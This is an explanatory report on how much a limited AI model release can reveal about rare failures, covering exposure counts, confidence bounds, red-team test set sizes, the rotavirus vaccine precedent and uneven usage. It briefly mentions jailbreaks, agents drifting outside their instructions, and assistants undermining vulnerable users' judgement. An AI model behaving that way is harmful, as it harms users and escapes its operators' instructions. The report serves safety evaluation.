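# What a limited AI release can reveal about rare failures

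## What a limited release is and what it is asked to show

Developers of large AI models usually release a new model in stages. Staff use it first, followed by a limited group of outsiders, the *cohort*, made up of either organisations the developer has picked or a small share of existing users. If nothing serious turns up, the developer opens the model to everyone. The cohort uses the model under real conditions while few people can come to harm, and its experience is the last evidence the developer can gather before the general public has access. How good that evidence is depends on how often the model fails. A cohort of almost any size will turn up a fault that spoils one answer in fifty, but it may miss harmful behaviour that occurs once in a million uses or less often.

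The argument for a limited release starts with the small scale of ordinary tests. Before release, developers run *evaluations*, in which they score a model's results on a prepared set of prompts or tasks. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* notes that an evaluation may cover thousands of examples, while a model in public use may process billions of queries a day. A *jailbreak*, a trick for getting round a model's safety training, can fail thousands of times in testing and then work after, say, a million attempts in public use.

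Internal use adds some evidence, though not on that scale. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, describes an evaluation of the model's alignment, meaning whether it does what people intend. The result could block even OpenAI's own staff from using the model. The overview also reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks in Codex, the company's coding tool. A behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any one task would appear in about one in nineteen such simulations.

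Outside users make more requests than internal testers do, including some that nobody at the company thought to test. OpenAI gave a similar reason in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) for phasing the release of an earlier model in June. It wrote that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people may use a model or combine it with other tools. If these users encounter a serious fault, the developer can retrain the model, add a filter or withdraw access before the fault reaches the public.

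### Limited releases in 2026

In that June release, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 partners, each individually approved by the US government, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI did not disclose the partners' names or what kinds of organisation they were. The government had asked OpenAI to limit the release. The partners could use the model only through Codex and the API, the interface that other software uses to call a model.

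Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, had a larger cohort. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports roughly 50 initial partners in early April and about 150 more organisations in June, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before gaining access. Customers of Amazon's cloud service could use the model only if their organisation was on an initial allow-list, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

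OpenAI published no such figure for GPT-6 Astra. On 3 September it released the model to "a limited set of organizations" and promised access to paying ChatGPT subscribers and API customers "over the coming days", according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The first organisations belonged to Daybreak Access, a vetted-access programme, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Under the plan in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a smaller group of "alpha testers", whose number is also unpublished, got the model's advanced cybersecurity functions. By November OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported. That month OpenAI also released its security model GPT-6 Cyber, again without giving a number. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity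 Rating* describes the recipients only as a small group of vetted customers.

The published numbers count organisations, which is a poor measure of use because one partner may be three engineers trying the model for an afternoon, while another may run it day and night over millions of lines of code. Anthropic reports that every Glasswing partner was using Mythos Preview at large scale within weeks, and that together they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Fifty such partners could easily send more queries than ten thousand people chatting, though most of those queries would concern security work, and they would come from trusted professionals who aren't representative of the public. Without a count of queries, nobody outside the company can work out how much a trial with no reported failures shows about rare ones.

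It would be unfair to judge these releases only as measurements, because their developers also had other aims. Mythos Preview went to defenders first so that they could repair their software before attackers had comparable tools. Astra's early limit to businesses had a similar purpose, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). OpenAI did want to learn from the GPT-5.6 preview whether its safeguards held back misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their normal work. A few dozen busy organisations can answer the second question well, because they will notice within days if a safeguard blocks ordinary work too often. But they may be far too few to reveal rare failures, and neither OpenAI's two launch announcements nor Anthropic's account of Glasswing gives a failure rate that the limited stage was supposed to rule out.

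There is also pressure to keep a limited release short. OpenAI objected to government-controlled access as a lasting arrangement because it keeps the best tools from users, companies and the people who defend computer systems. When Astra's staggered rollout frustrated customers, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and promised broader access soon, as TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported. These drawbacks are real, but other things being equal, a trial half as long provides half as many occasions for a failure to appear.

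### Exposures, rates and bounds

Such an occasion is an *exposure*, and what counts as one depends on the failure. If a model might print somebody's password in an answer, each query is an exposure. If an agent (a model that carries out a task through many steps on its own) might drift outside its instructions over a long job, the natural exposure is the whole session. For harm that builds up in one person over weeks of conversation, each user is an exposure. The *failure rate* is the probability that one exposure produces the harmful behaviour. A rate means little unless the type of exposure is known, because one failure per million queries and one per million users are very different claims about the same product.

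Exposures are *independent*, like successive rolls of a die, if the outcome of one does not change the probability that another will fail. Thirty attempts by the same person to get the same forbidden answer are not independent, because whatever makes the model fail on the first wording probably makes it more likely to fail on the next. Most simple formulas for rare events assume independence, so they overstate how informative a trial is when its exposures resemble one another.

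*Power* is the probability that a cohort shows a failure, or some set number of failures, if the true failure rate has a given value. A trial's power therefore depends on the rate assumed. The same trial may have high power against a fault that occurs once in ten thousand queries and almost none against a fault that occurs once in a billion. Power is most useful before the trial, when a developer is deciding how many users to admit and for how long.

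The useful result of a trial is an *upper bound*, the highest failure rate still compatible with what the cohort showed, usually stated at 95% confidence. If a trial ends without a failure, the upper bound is the rate at which a trial of that size would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one. Any higher rate would have made a trial with no failures unlikely, so the developer rejects it. Rates below the bound remain possible, including rates that would be intolerable after release.

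### The running example

Real developers publish little about their cohorts, so this report's running example is invented. A developer gives a new model to 10,000 users for four weeks. Each user sends 50 queries a week, for a total of 2 million queries, or 500,000 sessions of four queries each. The developer then releases the model to 100 million people, who use it at the same rate and send 5 billion queries a week.

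The example assumes that every user is equally active, exposures are independent, the cohort makes the same kinds of requests as the public, and somebody notices every failure. None of these assumptions holds in a real trial, but together they give a baseline for measuring how much the results suffer when one of them is violated. Under these assumptions, the expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of queries.

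| Failure rate per query | Expected failures in the four-week trial | Expected failures per week after release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 500,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.2 | 500 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.02 | 50 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.002 | 5 |

A one-in-a-million failure should thus occur twice in the whole trial and 5,000 times in every week after release, or about once every two minutes. The public sends as many queries in roughly four minutes as the entire trial contains. For the rarer failures lower down the table, the trial will almost certainly contain no cases, though many will still occur after release. Fifty failures a week would be a scandal if each wiped a customer's files, but at that rate only about one trial in fifty would contain even a single case.

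These columns show a trade-off. A limited release is attractive because it keeps the expected number of harmful events low, but the developer also hopes to observe those events. Halving the cohort halves both the expected harm during the trial and the expected number of warnings. The trade-off remains at any cohort size as long as the developer only waits for failures to happen in ordinary use.

The example is modest compared with the largest services. OpenAI said at a briefing on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, as reported in Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count* gives a July 2025 figure of more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, or 17.5 billion a week. OpenAI has not published a newer count, according to Elfsight, a software vendor that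 tracks such statistics. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would occur 17,500 times a week.

ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, according to a table in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, so each user sent about 25 prompts a week on average, half the pace in the running example. At that rate, today's 1.2 billion users would send 30 billion prompts a week. They may well send more, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that people who had been using ChatGPT for six months sent 50% more messages a day than when they signed up. The estimate is rough, but at any plausible volume the real gap between a small trial and a full release is wider than the one in the running example.

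### Three questions for a cohort

People who say a trial should "catch" rare failures may mean any of three things, and a cohort that is adequate for one can be useless for another.

They may mean that the failure should appear at least once. For very severe behaviour this can be enough, because a single recognised case gives the developer something to investigate and a reason to stop. In the running example, a one-in-a-million failure has an expected count of two, but about 14% of such trials would contain no failures by chance, so the power is about 86%. For a failure ten times rarer, the power drops to 18%.

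Developers may instead want to know whether the new model fails more often than the old one. This is usually the question with faults that no developer has managed to remove altogether, since another case is expected and only the rate matters. In *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models* (2025), Brendan Burns of Microsoft, describing work on the company's Azure Copilot, notes that a new model rarely gives a clean "working" or "broken" signal. Some responses get better, others get worse, and a regression shows only in the aggregate. Burns was discussing performance in general, but regressions in rare failures are especially hard to detect because the aggregate contains so few events. Suppose the old model failed once per million queries and the new one fails twice as often. Over two million queries, the expected number of failures rises from two to four. But a cohort using the old model would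 see four or more by luck in one trial out of seven, and a cohort using the new model would see two or fewer in almost one trial out of four. A developer who sees three failures has learned very little about whether the rate has doubled, even if months of public use have established the old rate precisely.

Or they may be asking what the developer can exclude if the trial ends and nobody has seen a failure. Most decisions to widen access depend on this question, since a developer who has seen a grave failure will presumably not proceed. The failure rate may still be above zero. If 2 million independent queries produce no failure, the upper bound on the rate is about 1.5 per million, by the rule of three (divide three by the number of exposures). At 5 billion queries a week, that rate would produce 7,500 failures a week, and a four-week trial with no observed failures cannot exclude it.

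## How many exposures it takes to see or rule out a rare failure

The power of 86% and the bound of 1.5 per million both come from the chance that a trial contains no failure at all. If an exposure fails with probability p, it ends harmlessly with probability 1 − p. For independent exposures these probabilities multiply, so the chance that n of them all end harmlessly is

(1 − p)^n

When p is small, 1 − p is almost exactly e^(−p), where e is about 2.718, and the formula becomes e^(−np). The product np is the expected number of failures. Two trials with the same expected number therefore have the same chance of showing no failures, even if one had a thousand exposures to a more common fault and the other had a billion exposures to a rarer one.

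If a failure occurs on average once in a million queries, a trial of a million queries has a 37% chance (e^(−1)) of containing no failures. Some trials of that size contain two or three. In the running example, where the expected count is two, the chance of seeing none is 13.5% (e^(−2)).

A developer planning a trial needs the formula the other way round. Let δ be the chance of missing the failure that the developer is prepared to accept. Setting e^(−np) equal to δ and solving for n gives

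n = ln(1/δ) / p

where ln is the natural logarithm. The numerator is 0.69 for an even chance of seeing the failure, 3.0 for a 95% chance and 4.6 for a 99% chance.

| Failure rate | Exposures for a 50% chance of seeing it | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,000 | 300,000 | 461,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 693,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million |
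| 1 in 10 million | 6.9 million | 30 million | 46 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 69 million | 300 million | 461 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 693 million | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more exposures, while a failure ten times rarer takes ten times as many. The running example's cohort sends 500,000 queries a week, so it would need six weeks instead of four for a 95% chance of showing a one-in-a-million failure. For a one-in-ten-million failure, it would need sixty weeks, or 150,000 users for four weeks. A one-in-a-billion failure would take 3 billion queries, or 15 million users for four weeks, which is too many people for a limited release. The public would send that many queries in just over four days.

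### Public red-team test sets

The same formula applies to the tests that developers run before giving outsiders access to a model. In *red-teaming*, testers try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model, often using a public set of harmful requests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a model with a given harm rate would pass such a test without giving a single harmful answer. The calculation uses the actual sizes of eight public test sets, which range from 250 to 2,100 prompts, but Kaur assumed the harm rates because developers have published few measured ones.

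| Assumed harm rate per prompt | Chance of no harmful answer in 520 prompts | In 2,100 prompts | In 10,000 prompts | In 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, one of the most widely cited sets, has 520 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer to one such prompt in a thousand would get through all 520 without giving one about three times in five. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 2,995 prompts, more than any of the eight sets contains. The largest, with 2,100, is a multiple-choice quiz about safety and isn't designed to draw out harmful answers. If the model gave a harmful answer to only one prompt in a million, the chance of seeing any with AdvBench would be about one in two thousand.

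Kaur does not conclude that such tests are useless. If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100, a test with 299 prompts has a 95% chance of producing at least one, and seven of the eight sets are larger than that. A clean result on AdvBench is therefore good evidence that the rate is below one in 100, but it barely helps to distinguish between much lower rates. For example, a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts is 77% as likely to pass cleanly as one that fails once in 2,000.

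These percentages follow from the assumed rates and the independence of the prompts. Their meaning for public use is less clear, because red-team prompts are hostile by design and a model presumably fails on them more often than on ordinary queries. A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate for prompts of that kind, but nobody can convert that limit into a rate for the public without knowing how the two kinds of prompt are related. Outside readers often cannot calculate even the limit. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on frontier models, Kaur found only one measured harm for which the developer had given both the exact number of failures and the exact number of trials.

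### What a clean trial excludes

Once a trial has ended without a failure, n is fixed, and the same equation yields the upper bound. Set the chance of seeing nothing to 5% and solve for the rate:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. Medical researchers call this approximation the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, traces its first appearance in the medical literature to 1975. The best-known account is a 1983 article by the statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons and advised using it for more than 30 patients. It is still fairly accurate for 20 patients, giving 15% against an exact 14%. For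 the 2 million queries of the running example, the difference is negligible.

Some statisticians would put the bound higher. Bland, in *Detecting a single event*, sets the chance of seeing nothing to 2.5%, because a conventional 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end. This raises the bound from 3/n to about 3.7/n. In the running example, it goes from 1.5 to 1.8 per million, or from 7,500 to roughly 9,200 failures a week after release. With no failures observed, the lower end of the interval is always zero, so it seems reasonable to put the whole 5% at the upper end. But a developer who publishes a bound should state which convention it follows.

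The 95% describes how the method performs over many trials. It does not mean there is a 5% probability that this particular model's rate lies above the bound, though people easily read it that way. Finding that probability takes a Bayesian calculation, which starts from how plausible each rate was before the trial.

A clean trial also doesn't indicate that the failure rate is zero. With a true rate of one in ten million, 82% of trials like the running example would be clean. With one in a billion, 99.8% would be, and a model that can never fail would pass every time. A clean result gives a developer almost no way to tell these three models apart, although the first fails a hundred times as often as the second. Eypasch and colleagues found surgeons mistaking a clean record for zero risk. They collected published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from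 an injured major blood vessel, and applied the rule of three to each. Depending on the series, the true risk could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100. They called it "premature or even irresponsible" to recommend an operation based on a single such series.

The opposite mistake is to treat the bound as an estimate. A smaller trial gives a higher bound without making the model more dangerous. According to the drug-safety review, regulators tell companies to use the rule of three when classifying the frequency of a side effect that appeared only after marketing. This can make a very rare effect look more common than it is. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose 2/(5n) as a best estimate when nothing has gone wrong. For the running example, that is 0.2 per million, or 1,000 failures a week. They chose the formula because it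 minimizes the largest expected error, and a different criterion would give a different number. The estimate may be useful for comparing two faults that have not yet appeared. The bound is the safer guide for deciding whether to release a model that might do grave harm, because the developer has no evidence against any rate below it.

### After the first failure

The method that the statisticians Clopper and Pearson devised extends the bound to trials with failures in them. After k failures, the upper bound is the rate at which a trial of the same size would have only a 5% chance of producing k failures or fewer. With k = 0 this is the equation behind the rule of three. With k = 1 there are two ways to get so few failures, none or exactly one, and their probabilities add up:

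(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

If m is the expected count np, this is very nearly e^(−m)(1 + m) = 0.05, which gives m = 4.74. The upper bound after one failure is therefore about 4.7/n. For larger k, one needs a computer. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) gives the bound as a quantile of the beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which standard statistical software calculates directly. The bound is exact in the sense that its actual confidence never drops below the stated 95%, however small the trial.

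| Failures in 2 million queries | Upper bound on the expected count | Upper bound per million queries | Failures per week after release at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.5 | 7,500 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 2.4 | 11,900 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 3.1 | 15,700 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 3.9 | 19,400 |
| 5 | 10.51 | 5.3 | 26,300 |

One failure raises the upper bound by a little under 60%. The lower bound changes more. A rate of zero is now impossible, and by the same reasoning the developer can reject any rate so low that a trial would have had less than a 5% chance of showing even one failure. That lower bound is about 0.05/n, or one in 39 million. After release, the model would thus fail between 130 and 11,900 times a week, with 95% confidence in each limit taken separately. This range is too wide to be a good basis for planning, but the developer now has a transcript to study, which is probably more useful than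 the estimate.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, an early model, reported that it answered 4 of 328 test prompts more harmfully than a standard refusal. Kaur calculated an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. The rate per answer is unknown because Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt and did not say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

All these bounds assume independent exposures. GS and colleagues met this assumption by testing control software in a simulator, which they restarted from a fresh random state before every run. Developers can't reset a chatbot's users this way, so exposures in a limited release may not be independent.

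### When one sighting is too few

A single failure may not convince anyone, because the log may be incomplete or the user may have provoked the answer for fun. Engineers also tend to move on from faults they cannot reproduce. Comparing several cases shows what they have in common, such as the same tool or the same odd phrasing. OpenAI has used a threshold of ten occurrences in its work on replaying recorded conversations.

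To have a 95% chance of seeing at least ten failures, a trial must be large enough that the expected number is 15.7. If each exposure has probability p of failure, that takes about 15.7/p exposures. Ten million queries would produce ten one-in-a-million failures on average, but the chance of seeing ten or more would be only 54%.

| Failures wanted | Expected count for a 95% chance | Queries at a rate of 1 in a million | Weeks with the cohort of 10,000 |
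|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 million | 6 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 4.7 million | 9 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 6.3 million | 13 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 9.2 million | 18 |
| 10 | 15.7 | 15.7 million | 31 |

The expected counts for one, two and three failures equal the upper bounds after none, one and two, because both come from setting the chance of too few failures to 5%.

Seeing a failure ten times takes only about five times as many queries as seeing it once, but that is still far more than the cohort in the running example can supply. Within four weeks, the cohort has about one chance in 20,000 of seeing a one-in-a-million failure ten times. It can count on ten sightings only if the failure occurs about eight times per million queries, or once in 127,000. A developer who waits for ten sightings before acting will in effect ignore failures much rarer than that.

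### Several unknown faults at once

The calculations so far concern one fault, but a new model may have many. Suppose it has twenty unrelated faults, each with a rate of one in a million. The trial in the running example has a 13.5% chance of missing any given fault, so on average it misses between two and three of the twenty. Only about one such trial in eighteen would reveal them all.

To have a 95% chance of seeing every fault, the developer must be stricter about each. The simplest method divides the accepted chance of a miss equally among them, which leaves 5%/20, or 0.25%, for each fault. With K faults the formula becomes

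n = ln(K/δ) / p

For twenty faults this gives 6 million queries, twice the requirement for one. A hundred faults take 7.6 million and a thousand take 9.9 million. Nobody knows in advance how many faults a model has, but the requirement grows with the logarithm of that number, so a developer who guesses too low by a factor of ten needs only another 2.3 million queries. Misjudging the rates has a much larger effect. If one of the twenty faults occurs once in ten million queries instead of once in a million, that fault alone requires 30 million.

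If the cohort has seen no failure of any kind in 2 million queries, the bound of 1.5 per million needs no such correction, because it applies to the combined rate of all faults, however many there are.

### Telling a worse model from an unlucky one

To test whether the new model fails more often than the old one, the developer needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. The rule may flag a model that is no worse, or miss one that is worse. A common standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of a stated size.

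Suppose long public use has established the old model's failure rate exactly, at one per million queries, and the developer wants to detect a doubling of that rate in a new model. The smallest trial that meets the standard has about 9.1 million queries, and the developer raises the alarm at fifteen failures. A model with the old rate would average nine failures and reach fifteen in about 4.5% of trials, while a model with double that rate would average eighteen and reach fifteen in 80% of them. The cohort in the running example would need eighteen weeks to make that many queries.

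Often nobody knows the old rate that precisely, perhaps because the users have changed or the company has only recently begun to record the fault. The developer can then give the old model to one group and the new model to another of equal size over the same weeks. If the two models are equally prone to fail, each failure is equally likely to come from either group. If the new model fails twice as often, two-thirds of the failures should come from its group. Distinguishing these two cases is like testing a coin for bias, and it takes about sixty failures to meet the same standard. At the assumed rates, that requires about 20 million queries in each group, or 40 million in total. Kaur's method gives a similar answer. It takes 3,679 prompts per model to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, which scales to 18.4 million per model for rates of two and one per million. The small difference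 arises because Kaur's approximation treats the count of failures as if it could take any value, while real failures come in whole numbers.

None of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 80% power to detect even a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. The best has 59% power, and AdvBench has 23%. When a company reports that a new model has halved the rate of some rare harm, based on a few hundred prompts, chance alone could often explain the result.

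Large changes are far easier to detect. If the old model has a known failure rate of one per million and the new one fails ten times as often, 300,000 queries are enough to meet the standard, and two failures are enough to signal an increase. The cohort in the running example sends that many queries in less than five days. Over the full four weeks, the smallest increase it can detect with 80% power is roughly fourfold. A limited release can therefore work quite well for detecting that a model has become much worse at something, but smaller changes go unnoticed.

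Checking for more faults makes false alarms more likely. A developer who compares twenty unrelated faults, allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, has up to a 64% chance of at least one when nothing has changed. A stricter limit for each fault prevents this, but each comparison then needs more queries.

### The rotavirus vaccines

Vaccine makers faced these problems in the 1990s, and the harm they were looking for also occurs in unvaccinated children. In intussusception, part of an infant's bowel folds into the part next to it and blocks it. This happens to between one in 2,000 and one in 3,000 children before the age of one, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's page *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*. A single case in a trial therefore doesn't prove that the vaccine caused it, and researchers have to compare the rates with and without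 the vaccine. AI developers have the same problem with any harm that a user might have suffered without the model.

In August 1998, RotaShield became the first vaccine approved in the United States against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. The safety evidence came from 27 trials in which 10,054 infants received one of several candidate vaccines, about 7,000 of them RotaShield. Five of the 10,054 developed intussusception, compared with one of 4,633 infants on placebo. The researchers looked for a link and found none, because the difference was not statistically significant. More than two thirds of the infants were in the vaccine group, so even if vaccination had no effect on the risk, at least five of the six cases would have occurred in that group 39% of the time. The manufacturer listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and doctors began giving the vaccine.

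By June 1999, infants had received about 1.5 million doses of RotaShield, and by early July the national reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* estimated that chance alone would produce 14 to 16 cases in the week after a dose, so the number of reports was not alarming in itself. But doctors do not report every case, and 12 of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. Early data from California and Minnesota also suggested a higher risk, though neither set was large enough to be conclusive. CDC advised doctors to postpone further vaccination, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October. CDC later estimated that the vaccine caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants. At the lower rate, the 7,000 infants who received RotaShield in trials would have had 0.7 extra cases on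 average, with about an even chance of having none.

The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines planned for a harm of that size, and each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants. According to *Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants*, this was enough to reveal a risk between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 10,000. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes the design of Merck's trial for its vaccine, RotaTeq. New vaccines usually reach the market after trials with 5,000 to 10,000 people, but Merck planned for at least 60,000 infants, half of them on placebo. If the result was still unclear, it would add groups of 10,000, up to a total of 100,000. After each confirmed case, an independent board learned whether the child had received the vaccine or the placebo, and it could recommend stopping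 the trial as soon as the vaccine group had significantly more cases. In simulations, a vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk triggered this rule 85% to 91% of the time.

Merck expected only about eight cases in the relevant weeks, so it set a lenient standard for success. The upper bound on the relative risk (the rate among vaccinated infants divided by the rate on placebo) could be no higher than ten. The trial had not met this standard at 60,000 infants, and Merck enrolled another 10,000. *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reports six cases among 34,035 vaccinated infants and five among 34,003 on placebo within 42 days of a dose. Adjusted for the repeated looks at the data, the relative risk was 1.6, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 6.4, so one of the largest vaccine trials ever run before approval had not excluded a sixfold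 increase in risk.

*Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants* later linked RotaTeq, once it was in general use, to about 1.5 extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 first doses, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 3.2. At that rate, Merck's trial would have had half an extra case on average and a 60% chance of none. By the zero-failure formula, a 95% chance of at least one extra case would have required 200,000 vaccinated infants, and Merck would have needed many more to distinguish that case from the ones that occur anyway.

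## Uneven usage and the choice between users, sessions and queries

The rotavirus researchers reported some risks per infant and others per dose, which differ because an infant receives more than one dose. AI developers have a similar choice. In the running example, the developer can put 2 million queries, 500,000 sessions or 10,000 users into the formulas, all from the same four weeks.

For a failure that can occur on anyone's query, such as the leaked password mentioned earlier, all 2 million queries count as exposures. But some failures depend on who the user is. A chatbot may reinforce a person's delusions or give real help to someone planning an attack, while everyone else could use it for years without triggering either failure. For these failures, the cohort provides only 10,000 exposures, one per user, because another query from a healthy person adds no evidence about how the model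 treats someone who is ill.

| Unit | Exposures in the trial | Upper bound if nobody sees a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 2 million | 1 in 667,000 queries |
| Session | 500,000 | 1 in 167,000 sessions |
| User | 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 users |

With a bound of one in 3,333 users, up to 30,000 people in a public of 100 million could be affected. The other rows also allow up to 30,000 failures in the first four weeks after release, because the public has 10,000 times as many users, sessions and queries as the cohort. The unit matters when the developer tries to lower the bound. Running the trial for eight weeks with the same users halves the bound per query but not the bound per user, which only new users can lower. If one user in a million is at risk, the cohort has a 1% chance of including such a person. A 95% chance would take 3 million users, 300 times the size of the cohort.

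### Rates per user and per message

In October 2025, OpenAI published both kinds of rate for three signs of distress among ChatGPT users. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes them as initial estimates that may change materially as the company's methods improve. Comparing the two kinds of rate requires the number of messages per person. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) gives totals for July 2025 that work out at about 26 messages per person a week. The last two columns of the table apply these figures to 10,000 users over one week.

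| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People among 10,000 users | Messages with the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 7 | 26 |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 15 | 129 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 15 | 77 |

If the 26 messages with signs of psychosis or mania came from random users, they would almost certainly come from 26 different people. The user rate implies only seven people, who average nearly four such messages each. Because the published rates are rounded, that average could be anywhere from about two to six. The gap is wider for suicide, partly because OpenAI included implicit signs in the message rate but only explicit ones in the user rate.

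These figures describe the users' condition, not how often ChatGPT responded badly, but they show how small the relevant part of a cohort can be. Suppose a new model responds badly to one in ten people with signs of psychosis or mania. In any one week, a cohort of 10,000 would include seven such people, and there is an even chance that the model would respond well to all seven. Even then, the upper bound on the share of such people it fails would be 35%. After release, it would respond badly to 7,000 such people a week.

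Counting messages makes the same evidence look far stronger. At a rate of 0.01%, 200 of the trial's 2 million queries show signs of psychosis or mania. A developer who treats them as 200 separate exposures would report an upper bound of 1.5%. Over four weeks, those messages could come from as few as seven people, if the same people show signs every week, or as many as 28, if no one does so in more than one week. A count of 28 would give a bound of about 10%. A rate per user therefore needs a stated period, and converting a weekly rate into a monthly one requires knowing how many people show signs in more than one week.

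Other research also points to risks that depend on the user. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations for signs that an AI assistant might undermine people's own judgement or choices. Such conversations were steadily more common among users who were more vulnerable or relied more heavily on the assistant. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which a few participants used ChatGPT far longer than the study required. These participants were also more likely to report lower well-being than at the start. Because they chose how long to use it, their heavy use may have been a cause or a symptom of lower well-being. The paper warns that effects on such a small group may not show up in a platform-wide average.

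### How concentrated AI use is

Usage is *heavy-tailed* if very heavy users are common enough to account for a large share of the total. In *Experiences from Integrating Large Language Model Chatbots into the Classroom* (2024), for example, 18 of the 214 students who used a course chatbot sent more than half of the messages. Human height is not heavy-tailed, since the tallest person in a town adds almost nothing to the combined height of its residents.

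Hospital staff at Duke University show a similar pattern in their use of Scout, an AI tool for searching patient records. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 80,465 tasks from 2,635 users between September 2025 and August 2026. The 20% of users with the most tasks per active day accounted for 59% of the tasks.

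Concentration is more extreme in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who used free GPT chatbots and agreed to publication. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) studied its English conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Among people who asked for fiction, 2% produced more than 80% of the conversations. WildChat is probably unusual. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared a later version with records from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat over-represents heavy users. The study removed 3,099 internet addresses, fewer than 0.2% of the total, which accounted for about a fifth of the conversations, though some of these addresses probably belonged to shared networks.

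The lowest figure comes from the social network X, where users can call on the assistant Grok in public. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 76.8% of users in its data from March to May 2025 had prompted Grok only once, and that the top 1% sent 8.56% of the prompts. But the data are a random sample of Grok's replies, so a person who prompted it ten times may appear only once. The true concentration is presumably higher.

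When usage is this uneven, a rate per conversation mostly reflects the heaviest users. Requests for fiction make up 34% of the English conversations in WildChat, but Gupta and colleagues found that this drops to 7.1% if each user contributes only one conversation. A failure that mainly affects fiction writers would look common in the first count and fairly rare in the second. Heavy users also behave differently from light ones. On Bing Copilot, people who were active on more days wrote more complex messages and did more professional work.

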